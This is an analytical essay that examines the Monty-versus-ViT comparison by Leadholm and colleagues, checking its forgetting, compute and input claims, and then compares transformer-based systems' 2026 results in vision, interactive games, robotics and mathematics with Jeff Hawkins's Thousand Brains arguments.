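To test continual learning, Leadholm and colleagues split the training into 77 tasks with one object in each. After each task, the system had to recognize all the objects it had been trained on so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the 77 tasks, while the pretrained ViT forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones.

Monty's result follows almost directly from its design, because learning a new object leaves the models of the others unchanged. After the last task, Monty should therefore have the same 77 models whatever order it learned the objects in. The researchers attribute the slight decline to the growing number of objects Monty can confuse, which isn't really forgetting. With two known objects, Monty only has to tell a mug apart from one other object, but with 77 it has many more chances to confuse the mug with something similar.

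For the ViT, one object per task is about the hardest arrangement possible. The network gives each known object a score, and training turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has learned the mug and now receives a picture of the hammer, which it scores 2 for "mug" and 0 for "hammer":

probability of hammer = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 12%

Training reduces the error by raising the hammer's score and lowering the mug's by the same amount. Every picture in the task shows the hammer, so nothing in the training keeps the mug's score high for any picture. The easiest solution is to answer "hammer" for every picture. A network that always named the latest object would be right half the time after two tasks and 1.3 percent of the time after 77.

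The researchers tried to limit the damage by stopping each task once the network got 90 percent of its training pictures right. With 14 pictures, that means 13. Studies of continual learning often use another remedy, which is to leave the scores of earlier objects out of the calculation while the network learns new ones. This works when a task contains several objects. With only one, the calculation becomes

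probability of hammer = e⁰ / e⁰ = 100%

and the error is zero before the network has learned anything. Leadholm and colleagues point this out themselves, and take it as a sign of how much deep learning depends on contrasts between objects. They also defend the one-object tasks as realistic. An animal that learns about edible fruits usually finds many of one kind together, and people seem to learn better when similar examples come in a row.

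That is a good reason to want a learner that can cope with such tasks, but not to compare Monty only with plain fine-tuning, which researchers have known since the 1980s to cause forgetting. The ViT had no replay, so it couldn't mix stored pictures of old objects with the new ones, and its only protection against forgetting was the early stopping. But Monty keeps a record of everything it has learned about each object and consults it during every test.

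A closer match would be a ViT with a memory. Someone could leave the pretrained weights alone, run each training picture through the network once, and store the resulting list of 768 numbers with the object's name. A new picture would then get the name of the stored list that it most resembles. This system couldn't overwrite old objects, because learning would never change a weight. For all 1,078 pictures, the memory would need

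1,078 × 768 ≈ 828,000 numbers

in addition to the network's 86 million weights. How accurately it would name the 77 objects is an open question, and it would give only a rough idea of their rotation. But if it did well, it would show that keeping memories separate is enough to prevent forgetting, with or without reference frames and movement.

Leadholm and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that Monty avoids forgetting only because its memory grows with each new object. They reply that Monty holds about 4 million numbers after learning all 77 objects, far fewer than the ViT's 86 million. They also cite an earlier model by Leadholm, Lewis and Ahmad, which used reference frames, had a fixed capacity and still resisted forgetting. They conclude that the resistance comes from local learning, in which each observation changes only a small part of the memory.

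This seems right, but comparing parameter counts adds little support. The ViT's 86 million weights stay nearly constant as it learns more objects, while Monty's memory grows by about 52,000 numbers per object and would pass 86 million at roughly 1,650 objects. A small memory can also be as well protected as a large one if nothing overwrites it. The model with fixed capacity provides better evidence, though it was tested on simple flat images. In the project's forum thread about the paper, a member of the Thousand Brains Project wrote that Monty might later switch to a fixed capacity, with performance declining gradually once the memory is full. Testing that version would show how much of Monty's present advantage depends on unlimited storage.

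### Where the factor of 528 million comes from

The most striking number in the paper is the cost of training. According to Leadholm and colleagues, Monty needed about 528 million times fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs) than the pretrained ViT to learn the 77 objects. They counted Monty's operations with a program that tracks its calculations as it runs. For the ViT they used an estimate:

training FLOPs = 3 × FLOPs to process one image × number of images × number of passes

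The factor of 3 is a standard rule of thumb. Computing an answer takes one unit of work, and computing how the error depends on each weight takes about two more. Neither count includes the simulator that produced the images.

Readers can check the size of the result using publicly available data. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists this ViT at about 17 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, or 34 billion FLOPs. Training on one image once therefore takes about 100 billion FLOPs. The table applies this figure to each stage and derives Monty's compute from the published ratio of 528 million.

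| Stage | Images × passes | Approximate FLOPs | Multiple of Monty's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14 million × 90 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 528 million |
| Fine-tuning | 1,078 × 25 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 11,300 |
| Training from scratch | 1,078 × 75 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 34,000 |
| Monty, all 77 objects | 1,078 × 1 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The paper misprints the ratio for the ViT trained from scratch as "34,0000", which could mean 34,000 or 340,000. The table shows that only 34,000 fits the researchers' method.

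Pretraining accounts for more than 99.99 percent of the 528 million. It happened once, years earlier, and anyone can download the result and adapt it to other tasks. If a thousand projects shared the pretraining computation equally, the ratio for each would fall to about 540,000. With a million projects, it would be about 12,000, hardly more than the ratio for fine-tuning alone. An estimate of the total computation behind a capable network should therefore include all of the pretraining, but an estimate of the computation needed to teach an existing network 77 new objects should include almost none of it.

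Even then, Monty's advantage is large. It has two parts. Processing one view costs Monty about 450 times less than training the ViT on one picture, and Monty processes each view only once, while the fine-tuned network needs 25 passes:

450 × 25 ≈ 11,300

The ViT with a memory described above would remove the second factor, because it would process each picture once without computing any slopes. Adding the 77 objects would then take about 150 times as many FLOPs as Monty's learning. This is still a clear advantage for Monty, but far smaller than a factor of 528 million.

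Monty's count is low partly because the researchers gave it the name and rotation of every object, so it could store each observation right away. Without these labels, Monty would also have to recognize each object while learning, which would add to the count.

FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to time and energy. Graphics processors are very efficient at the long, regular multiplications in a ViT. A processor that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in about half a minute and the training from scratch in under a minute and a half. Monty spends much of its time looking up nearby points in memory, which graphics processors do less efficiently. So the ratio shows that Monty needs very little arithmetic, but it doesn't show that Monty learns thousands of times faster on real hardware.

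Recognition is a harder test for Monty because the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned. Leadholm and colleagues still found that Monty was more accurate than the ViTs for the computation it used, even when it could see only one side of the object. When they let it move around the object and test its hypotheses, it needed far fewer FLOPs.

This advantage depends on the small number of objects. Each additional object adds one output to the ViT, which takes 768 multiplications on top of 17 billion. With 21,000 objects, the number of categories the ViT had learned in pretraining, the current version of Monty would need about 270 times as much computation, while the ViT would need about 0.1 percent more.

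### Equal views, unequal information

Both systems learned from the same 14 views, but they received different input from each view. The ViT gets one picture with 50,176 pixels, much of which may be black background. Monty's camera zooms in on one small patch after another, at 4,096 pixels each, so after 13 patches it has taken in more pixels than the ViT. Monty then reduces each patch to a few numbers, but it can measure them from a close-up, which may show details too small to see in a picture of the whole object.

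More importantly, the numbers Monty receives already describe the geometry of the surface. The ViT also receives depth, but only as a fourth set of pixel values. The weights for that channel started as an average of the color weights, so the network at first processes depth much like a grayscale photograph. It has to learn from 1,078 images how to extract the surface geometry that Monty's programmers built into its input.

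Leadholm and colleagues attribute Monty's rapid learning to local, associative storage together with reference frames. Their experiments can't separate the effects of these from that of the prepared input, since Monty had all of them and the ViT had none. Building in knowledge of geometry is still reasonable, and if a robot has a depth camera, its designers should use it.

It would help to compare Monty with a ViT that receives surface directions and curvatures as extra channels, and with a network designed for point clouds, which takes a set of locations in space as input and could learn from the same points that Monty stores. If either learned as quickly as Monty, the geometry would explain most of Monty's advantage in learning speed. The paper includes neither comparison, and it also leaves out specialist systems built to find an object's pose. A ViT made for naming photographs is a reasonable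 stand-in for mainstream computer vision, but nobody would choose it to find an object's rotation.

Some of the differences favored the ViT. It had learned from 14 million photographs, many of which presumably showed mugs, bananas and scissors, while Monty started with no training. The ViT also saw the whole object at once. Monty still matched it at naming objects after a handful of views, and most of these objections don't undermine that result. It shows that a program with good geometric measurements and no prior experience can learn a small set of rigid objects about as quickly as a network with extensive experience.

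### The paper and the announcement

Leadholm and colleagues write that their main purpose is to demonstrate what Monty can do, not to argue that Monty in its current form is better than all other learning systems. They included the ViTs because readers would want to know how deep learning does on the same task. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/07* (2025), a talk about the research behind the paper, the paper's internal name was "Demonstrate Monty's Capabilities".

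The Thousand Brains Project was much less careful in its forum announcement, where it wrote that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is "eight orders of magnitude more efficient". One of the first replies congratulated the team on beating ViTs in accuracy and efficiency, so at least some readers took the announcement to mean that Monty was better in general.

The first claim is true of the ViTs trained from scratch. Against the pretrained ViT, it holds for rotation and for learning one object at a time, but the paper describes the two as similar at naming objects from a few views. The efficiency claim refers to training and counts all the computation used in pretraining. The advantage is about four orders of magnitude if only the networks' training on the YCB pictures is counted. The announcement also says that Monty learns without "static datasets". This is true in that Monty takes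 in observations one after another, but in these experiments the observations came from a fixed set of rotations, with the correct answers attached.

The project has continued to present Monty this way. In a December 2025 talk published by the Thousand Brains Project, Leadholm contrasted sensorimotor learning with deep learning and described rapid learning, continual learning and computational efficiency as capabilities Monty has today. Monty does have all three for the objects in the paper, but showing that they set it apart from deep learning in general would require comparisons with stronger systems than those in these experiments.

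In the forum thread, the team said it was submitting the paper to a journal and that the paper was too long for most machine-learning conferences. A revised version from September 2025 still has the misprinted ratio. Goria and Park have since tested Monty from outside the project, but neither trained a ViT for comparison. The researchers have published their code, including the program that counts Monty's operations. Fine-tuning takes so little computation that others could easily add augmentation, a memory for old objects or a newer network.

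## How transformer-based systems now do on the same abilities

The ViT that Leadholm and colleagues compared with Monty was built to name objects in photographs. By late 2026, transformer-based systems also played unfamiliar games, controlled robots and proved theorems. These systems are a harder test of the claims by Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project that mainstream AI has a poor grasp of shape and space, needs enormous amounts of data, stops learning after training, and can't learn by acting. Researchers have run almost none of the same tests on Monty, so the newer results show how far each gap has closed, but not which approach is better.

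### Shape and texture

People recognize objects mostly by shape, while many neural networks rely more on texture, the fine pattern of a surface. Researchers measure the difference with cue-conflict images. One such image shows the outline of a cat filled with the wrinkled skin of an elephant, so a system that answers "cat" has followed the shape and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

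shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

People score about 96 percent for choosing shape over texture, whereas the standard image networks of the late 2010s mostly chose texture. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. Their later paper, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), compared 90 people with dozens of networks on 17 sets of distorted or altered images. The best networks, trained on far larger collections of pictures, matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets but still made different mistakes from people.

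Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model, so people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked such models to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 percent depending on the prompt, and accuracy changed little. The models evidently take in both kinds of information, and the wording of the question affects which they report. No prompt brought them close to the human score, even though an automatic search that used the test images themselves produced some of the prompts.

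The score is flawed because it ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape in 90 of 1,000 images, the texture in 10 and neither in the rest has a shape bias of 90 percent. A model that names the shape in 600 images and the texture in 300 scores only 67 percent, although it recognizes the shape more than six times as often.

The test images can also skew the results. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the software that paints one object's texture onto another can carry over some of the first object's outlines, so an answer counted as "texture" may actually be based on shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that making the background texture less prominent increased shape bias in every model. In another of its experiments, all the models chose shape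 more often than texture. People strongly prefer shape even on the original images, and they vary less than the models do.

A gap remains, but its size depends heavily on the test. Larger and more varied training data narrowed it without any reference frames being built into the models. Surface appearance also affects Monty, which was less accurate on all-blue objects.

### Objects in three dimensions

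A network that prefers shape may still fail to identify an object's orientation. The ViT comparison left out specialist pose estimators, which are Monty's natural rivals at that task. A well-known example is *FoundationPose* (2024), by Wen and colleagues at NVIDIA. It takes a color and depth image, together with either a digital model of the object or about 16 reference pictures taken from known positions. It then proposes many possible poses, renders the object in each, and uses a network with transformer layers to refine the proposals and pick the one that best fits the image. Wen and colleagues trained it on synthetic images. It can handle a new object without further training, and their tests included YCB objects in real, cluttered scenes.

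This is close to what Monty does. Both systems store an object's three-dimensional structure, form hypotheses about its pose and score them against the input, and both learn a new object from a similar number of views with known poses. FoundationPose has an easier task in one respect, because it is given the object's identity and rough location, whereas Monty has to identify the object from among 77. But FoundationPose's success on unfamiliar objects means that the ViT's large rotation errors are weak evidence about what transformers can do when engineers build them for the task. That success also supports part of Hawkins's argument, because it comes partly from the explicit model of the object in space that the designers gave FoundationPose, which is effectively a reference frame.

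General image networks have no such model. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen et al., 2024) tested them with pictures of objects from very different angles. The task was to tell which pictures showed the same object and which showed a different one, and some objects were abstract shapes nobody had seen before. The study collected about 35,000 trials from more than 500 people, who as a group did much better than every network tested. People also spent longer on the harder trials, while an image network does the same amount of computation for every picture.

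That 2024 result is already old. The mental-rotation study described earlier found that the newer DINOv3 networks keep information about viewpoint that older ones lose. Later systems can also reason at length about an image before they answer. The 2024 experiment therefore shows a weakness of image networks trained mainly on separate pictures, not necessarily of transformers in general.

### Exploring unfamiliar games

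ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, launched in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games.

A model needs some software, called a harness, to pass it the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize uses two kinds. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the scores as of early December, which the table combines with ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra:

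| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns has caused an argument. Constantin (2026) pointed out the gap for GPT-6 Astra in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and reported that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after the launch. OpenAI had already made the opposite complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense it.

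OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument. ARC Prize describes the adapter as adding memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, but the adapter score better reflects what a complete system can do.

These games test something close to what the Thousand Brains Project calls sensorimotor learning, because each action determines what the player sees next. Hawkins said in a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, that a sensor's movement could be virtual, as when a system explores the internet by following links. By that standard, a language model that plays an unfamiliar game is learning through movement.

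GPT-6 Astra also seems to build a model of what it explores. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. So the claim that transformers can only absorb data passively no longer holds, at least for the finished systems that people use.

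The games are much simpler than a kitchen, though. They are two-dimensional and turn-based, so they involve no noisy depth readings, slipping fingers or objects that fall while the player is thinking. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, so a run with few actions can still take a lot of computation. On the standard harness, the highest reasoning effort cost less than a medium effort, at $26,098 compared with $48,090. At the highest effort, the model reasoned longer before each move but finished in fewer moves.

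Monty has no score to compare with these. On The Jim Rutt Show in early 2025, Rutt asked Hawkins and Clay whether Monty might learn Atari games. Clay answered that it would first need models of how objects behave, such as how a ball moves. She expected Monty to be applied sooner to active sensing, for example in software that tells an untrained person where to move an ultrasound probe.

### Learning after training

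On the same program, Clay explained why she thinks deep networks are unsuited to learning by acting. Their training assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, which developers can arrange by shuffling a large dataset. A child or a robot can't shuffle its experiences this way, because what it learns affects what it does next and therefore which examples it meets.

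This explains well why training a network on a stream of experience is difficult, but a system can also learn without changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a program that runs an openly available language model without internet access. While playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, the program tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then writes what it has learned to files, including confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files remain when the model's input fills up and has to be cleared. The program scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card, and no weights changed in response to the test games.

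Such a program resists forgetting for the same reason Monty does, since adding a note doesn't change the others. But the program also has to find the right note later, and a hundred pages of notes on a game may not make the underlying model a better player in general. Retrieval has become a research subject of its own. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model the complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code, according to Faisal.

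Developers can also update the weights while limiting how much the model forgets. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models on a large body of new text while mixing in some of the old text and adjusting the size of the training steps. The models did about as well as models trained from scratch on all the text at once. Mixing in old data is called replay, and the ViT in the Monty comparison was trained without it. Replay works well for a company that has kept its training data, but less well for a household robot that has little storage and has to learn about a new tool quickly.

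Transformers don't always need huge datasets, either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights on about 1,000 ARC puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network stored part of what it learned in a separate short list of numbers for each puzzle, and its remaining weights held what the puzzles had in common. It solved 44 percent of the first version of ARC but only 7 percent of the harder second version. By December 2026, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the second version's public leaderboard.

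Vakde's score equals that of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network inspired by fast and slow processes in the brain. ARC Prize examined that model in 2025 and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place, so the brain-inspired part of the design apparently contributed little.

None of this gives a transformer the kind of memory Hawkins describes, in which a person forms a permanent model of a new tool after touching it a few times. A person who learns a game on Monday also plays other games slightly better on Tuesday. Today's systems can save notes on the games they play, but they still usually gain lasting skill from those games only when developers train the next version on them.

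### Robots

Hawkins's emphasis on movement should matter most in robotics. In the 2021 podcast, he predicted that robotics and AI would merge because the algorithms that control a robot would be the same sensorimotor algorithms that the brain uses. The two fields have come closer together, but mostly through transformers. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink", and outputs a series of movements for the robot's arms.

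In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested such a model, π0.5, outside the laboratory. It controlled a wheeled robot with two arms that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model was trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with much more data from other sources, including other kinds of robots and pictures and text from the web. The robot made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in carrying it out. Still, it could clear dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen, a task Monty can't attempt because it moves only its sensor.

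Robots compare much less well with people. On The Jim Rutt Show, Clay said that her one-year-old son could imitate something after watching her do it once, and that she saw no path for deep networks to do the same. Four hundred hours of practice is not excessive, since a toddler is awake for that long in about five weeks, but π0.5 also learned from web pictures and data from other robots, which a toddler does not need. Clay's example still fairly describes what robots lack, although π0.5 suggests that a large store of indirect experience can replace some direct experience.

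In the same interview, Hawkins imagined a harder case, in which robots sent to Mars to build a habitat would have to improvise when a tool broke, perhaps by looking for another object with the right shape to turn a screw. He did not think deep learning could run such robots, and he considered his own group's methods the only way to do it. No system of either kind has come close to this level of improvisation.

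### Mathematics and paid work

Hawkins's account of intelligence covers abstract thought as well as knowledge of physical objects such as mugs, so achievements in mathematics also count. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. ARC Prize's organizers see a connection with the games, because both require a system to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

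The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, which are more varied and less tidy than mathematical proofs, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on most projects, but the success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

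Nobody had to understand the neocortex to build transformer-based systems that produce new mathematics, even if those systems learned something like reference frames during training.

### What Hawkins said about language models

Hawkins has mixed claims about what language models can do with claims about how they work and what they cost. In a 2023 interview with Sima, *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, he said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and could only play back text based on what people had written. If this means that a language model can't produce knowledge beyond its training text, the proofs of 2026 have refuted it, because no human had written them.

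In the same interview, Hawkins said that without being able to move and interact with the world, ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do". This claim is harder to judge, since he named no task that would remain out of reach. It also applies only to systems that can't interact with the world. The systems that solve games and freelance projects run programs, look at the results and try again, so they do interact with a world, though seldom a physical one. Hawkins could fairly say that language models became much more useful once they could act, but it would be harder for him to argue that this required the brain's way of storing knowledge, which is the more distinctive part of his theory.

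Hawkins also made claims about mechanism. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, he described real neurons as prediction engines that depend on timing, and added, "I don't think you can build intelligence without them." He also thought that machines with humanlike intelligence could arrive within 20 years if AI researchers took up his ideas. A March 2021 interview ran under the headline *We’ll never have true AI without first understanding the brain*. Whether such claims have failed depends on what counts as intelligence or true AI. Hawkins judges a system by its inner workings, and by that standard even a very capable transformer doesn't qualify. Benchmark results can't refute the claims if they are read this way, but the claims are then no longer predictions about what transformers will be unable to do.

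Hawkins's claims that brains need far less data and power than deep learning have held up best. Language models can pick up a new rule from a few examples in their input, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. In *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, a thread on the project's forum, someone looked for a stronger claim they remembered him making, that language models would almost certainly not lead to human-level AI because they use so much energy. People who replied found only a question-and-answer page with the same wording as the 2023 interview, where Hawkins said he was not against more limited forms of AI and was pleased that Numenta could make them cheaper to run.

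He was at least partly right when he told Quach in 2024 that there was "pent up demand for something outside of transformers". Two years later, Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* relayed a *Wired* report on a new, well-funded attempt at something similar. One of its leaders, Reardon, wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less and adapts to its surroundings. According to the report, Reardon and his colleague Williams haven't yet worked out how.

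### Making transformers cheaper with an idea from the brain

Numenta has meanwhile applied one principle from neuroscience, the brain's sparse activity and sparse connections, to the networks that Hawkins criticizes. If 90 percent of a network's weights are zero, and 90 percent of the numbers they multiply are also zero, then the share of multiplications that can affect the result is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

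In principle, the network could skip 99 percent of its calculations. This is difficult on ordinary processors, which are fastest with long, regular blocks of numbers and lose time looking for the few that aren't zero. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) solved the problem by packing several sparse sets of weights into one dense block. It reported up to 100 times more throughput on chips with reconfigurable circuits. The network in that test recognized spoken commands and was not a transformer.

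Numenta then turned to transformers, and in January 2023 it announced a 123-fold increase in the speed of BERT, a language model from 2018, on Intel processors. The comparison changed both the processor and the version of the model, so the increase wasn't due to sparsity alone. BERT is also far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

In a 2023 commentary for Fortune, Subutai Ahmad of Numenta presented brain-based methods as a way to expand AI while protecting the climate. The savings from sparsity are real, but they are only weak evidence for the Thousand Brains theory, because sparsity makes a network cheaper without giving it movement, locations or models of objects. Engineers with no interest in the cortex also use it to save money. Frieder's game-playing program, for example, runs on a model that attends to only part of its earlier input, and Frieder removed some of the model's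 specialized subnetworks to fit it on the hardware.

### Does AI need to learn from the brain?

The best argument for brain-based AI starts from the fact that the brain does things no machine can yet do with so little energy or data. It runs on about 20 watts. A baby learns to speak from a couple of hundred thousand utterances, by Reardon's estimate, while a language model needs practically everything people have written. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of an August 2025 workshop, similarly argues that neuroscience could make AI more efficient and broader in scope. Its topics include embodiment, robotics, learning, and chips that work more like neurons. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Ahmad and two Microsoft researchers discussed much the same differences, comparing language models with the brain's distributed, continuously learning design.

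This side has some historical support. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and Quach notes that Geoffrey Hinton and others drew on computational neuroscience in the 1980s. It would be surprising if AI researchers had nothing more to learn from the brain. How efficiently a system learns also affects what it can do, because a robot that has to learn from its own experience may get only a few tries at each new task.

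The AI researcher Richard Sutton put the case against most sharply in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years, AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of thinking into their programs, and that this helped at first, but the programs then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. The brain's design is also a compromise with limits that engineers don't face. Neurons are slow, have to fit inside a skull and can't copy what they have learned to another brain. Millions of users can share one expensive round of training for a language model. If that costs less overall than having each machine learn like a child, a child's efficiency at learning matters less than it seems to.

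The comparison with the baby is also somewhat unfair. The baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and it learns one language, while the model learns dozens, along with law, chemistry and programming. Nobody knows how much of the difference in data these factors explain. Vakde's small transformer suggests that the usual way of training these networks wastes some data.

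The results of 2026 clearly favor Sutton on mathematics and other computer work. The argument is still open on household robots and lasting learning, where the brain remains far ahead. Neuroscientists aren't the only people with doubts about language models. The Artificial Human's *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* (2026), a BBC program, reported that leading researchers were setting up their own laboratories to look for other routes to AI.

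Even if those researchers are right, Hawkins may not be. An alternative to language models could learn from video or simulated worlds without being modeled on the cortex. It could also use ideas from the brain but leave out columns, as Numenta's sparse networks do. A system would support the Thousand Brains theory in particular only if it learned some physical skill from much less experience than competing systems, and lost that advantage when someone removed its reference frames or its voting.
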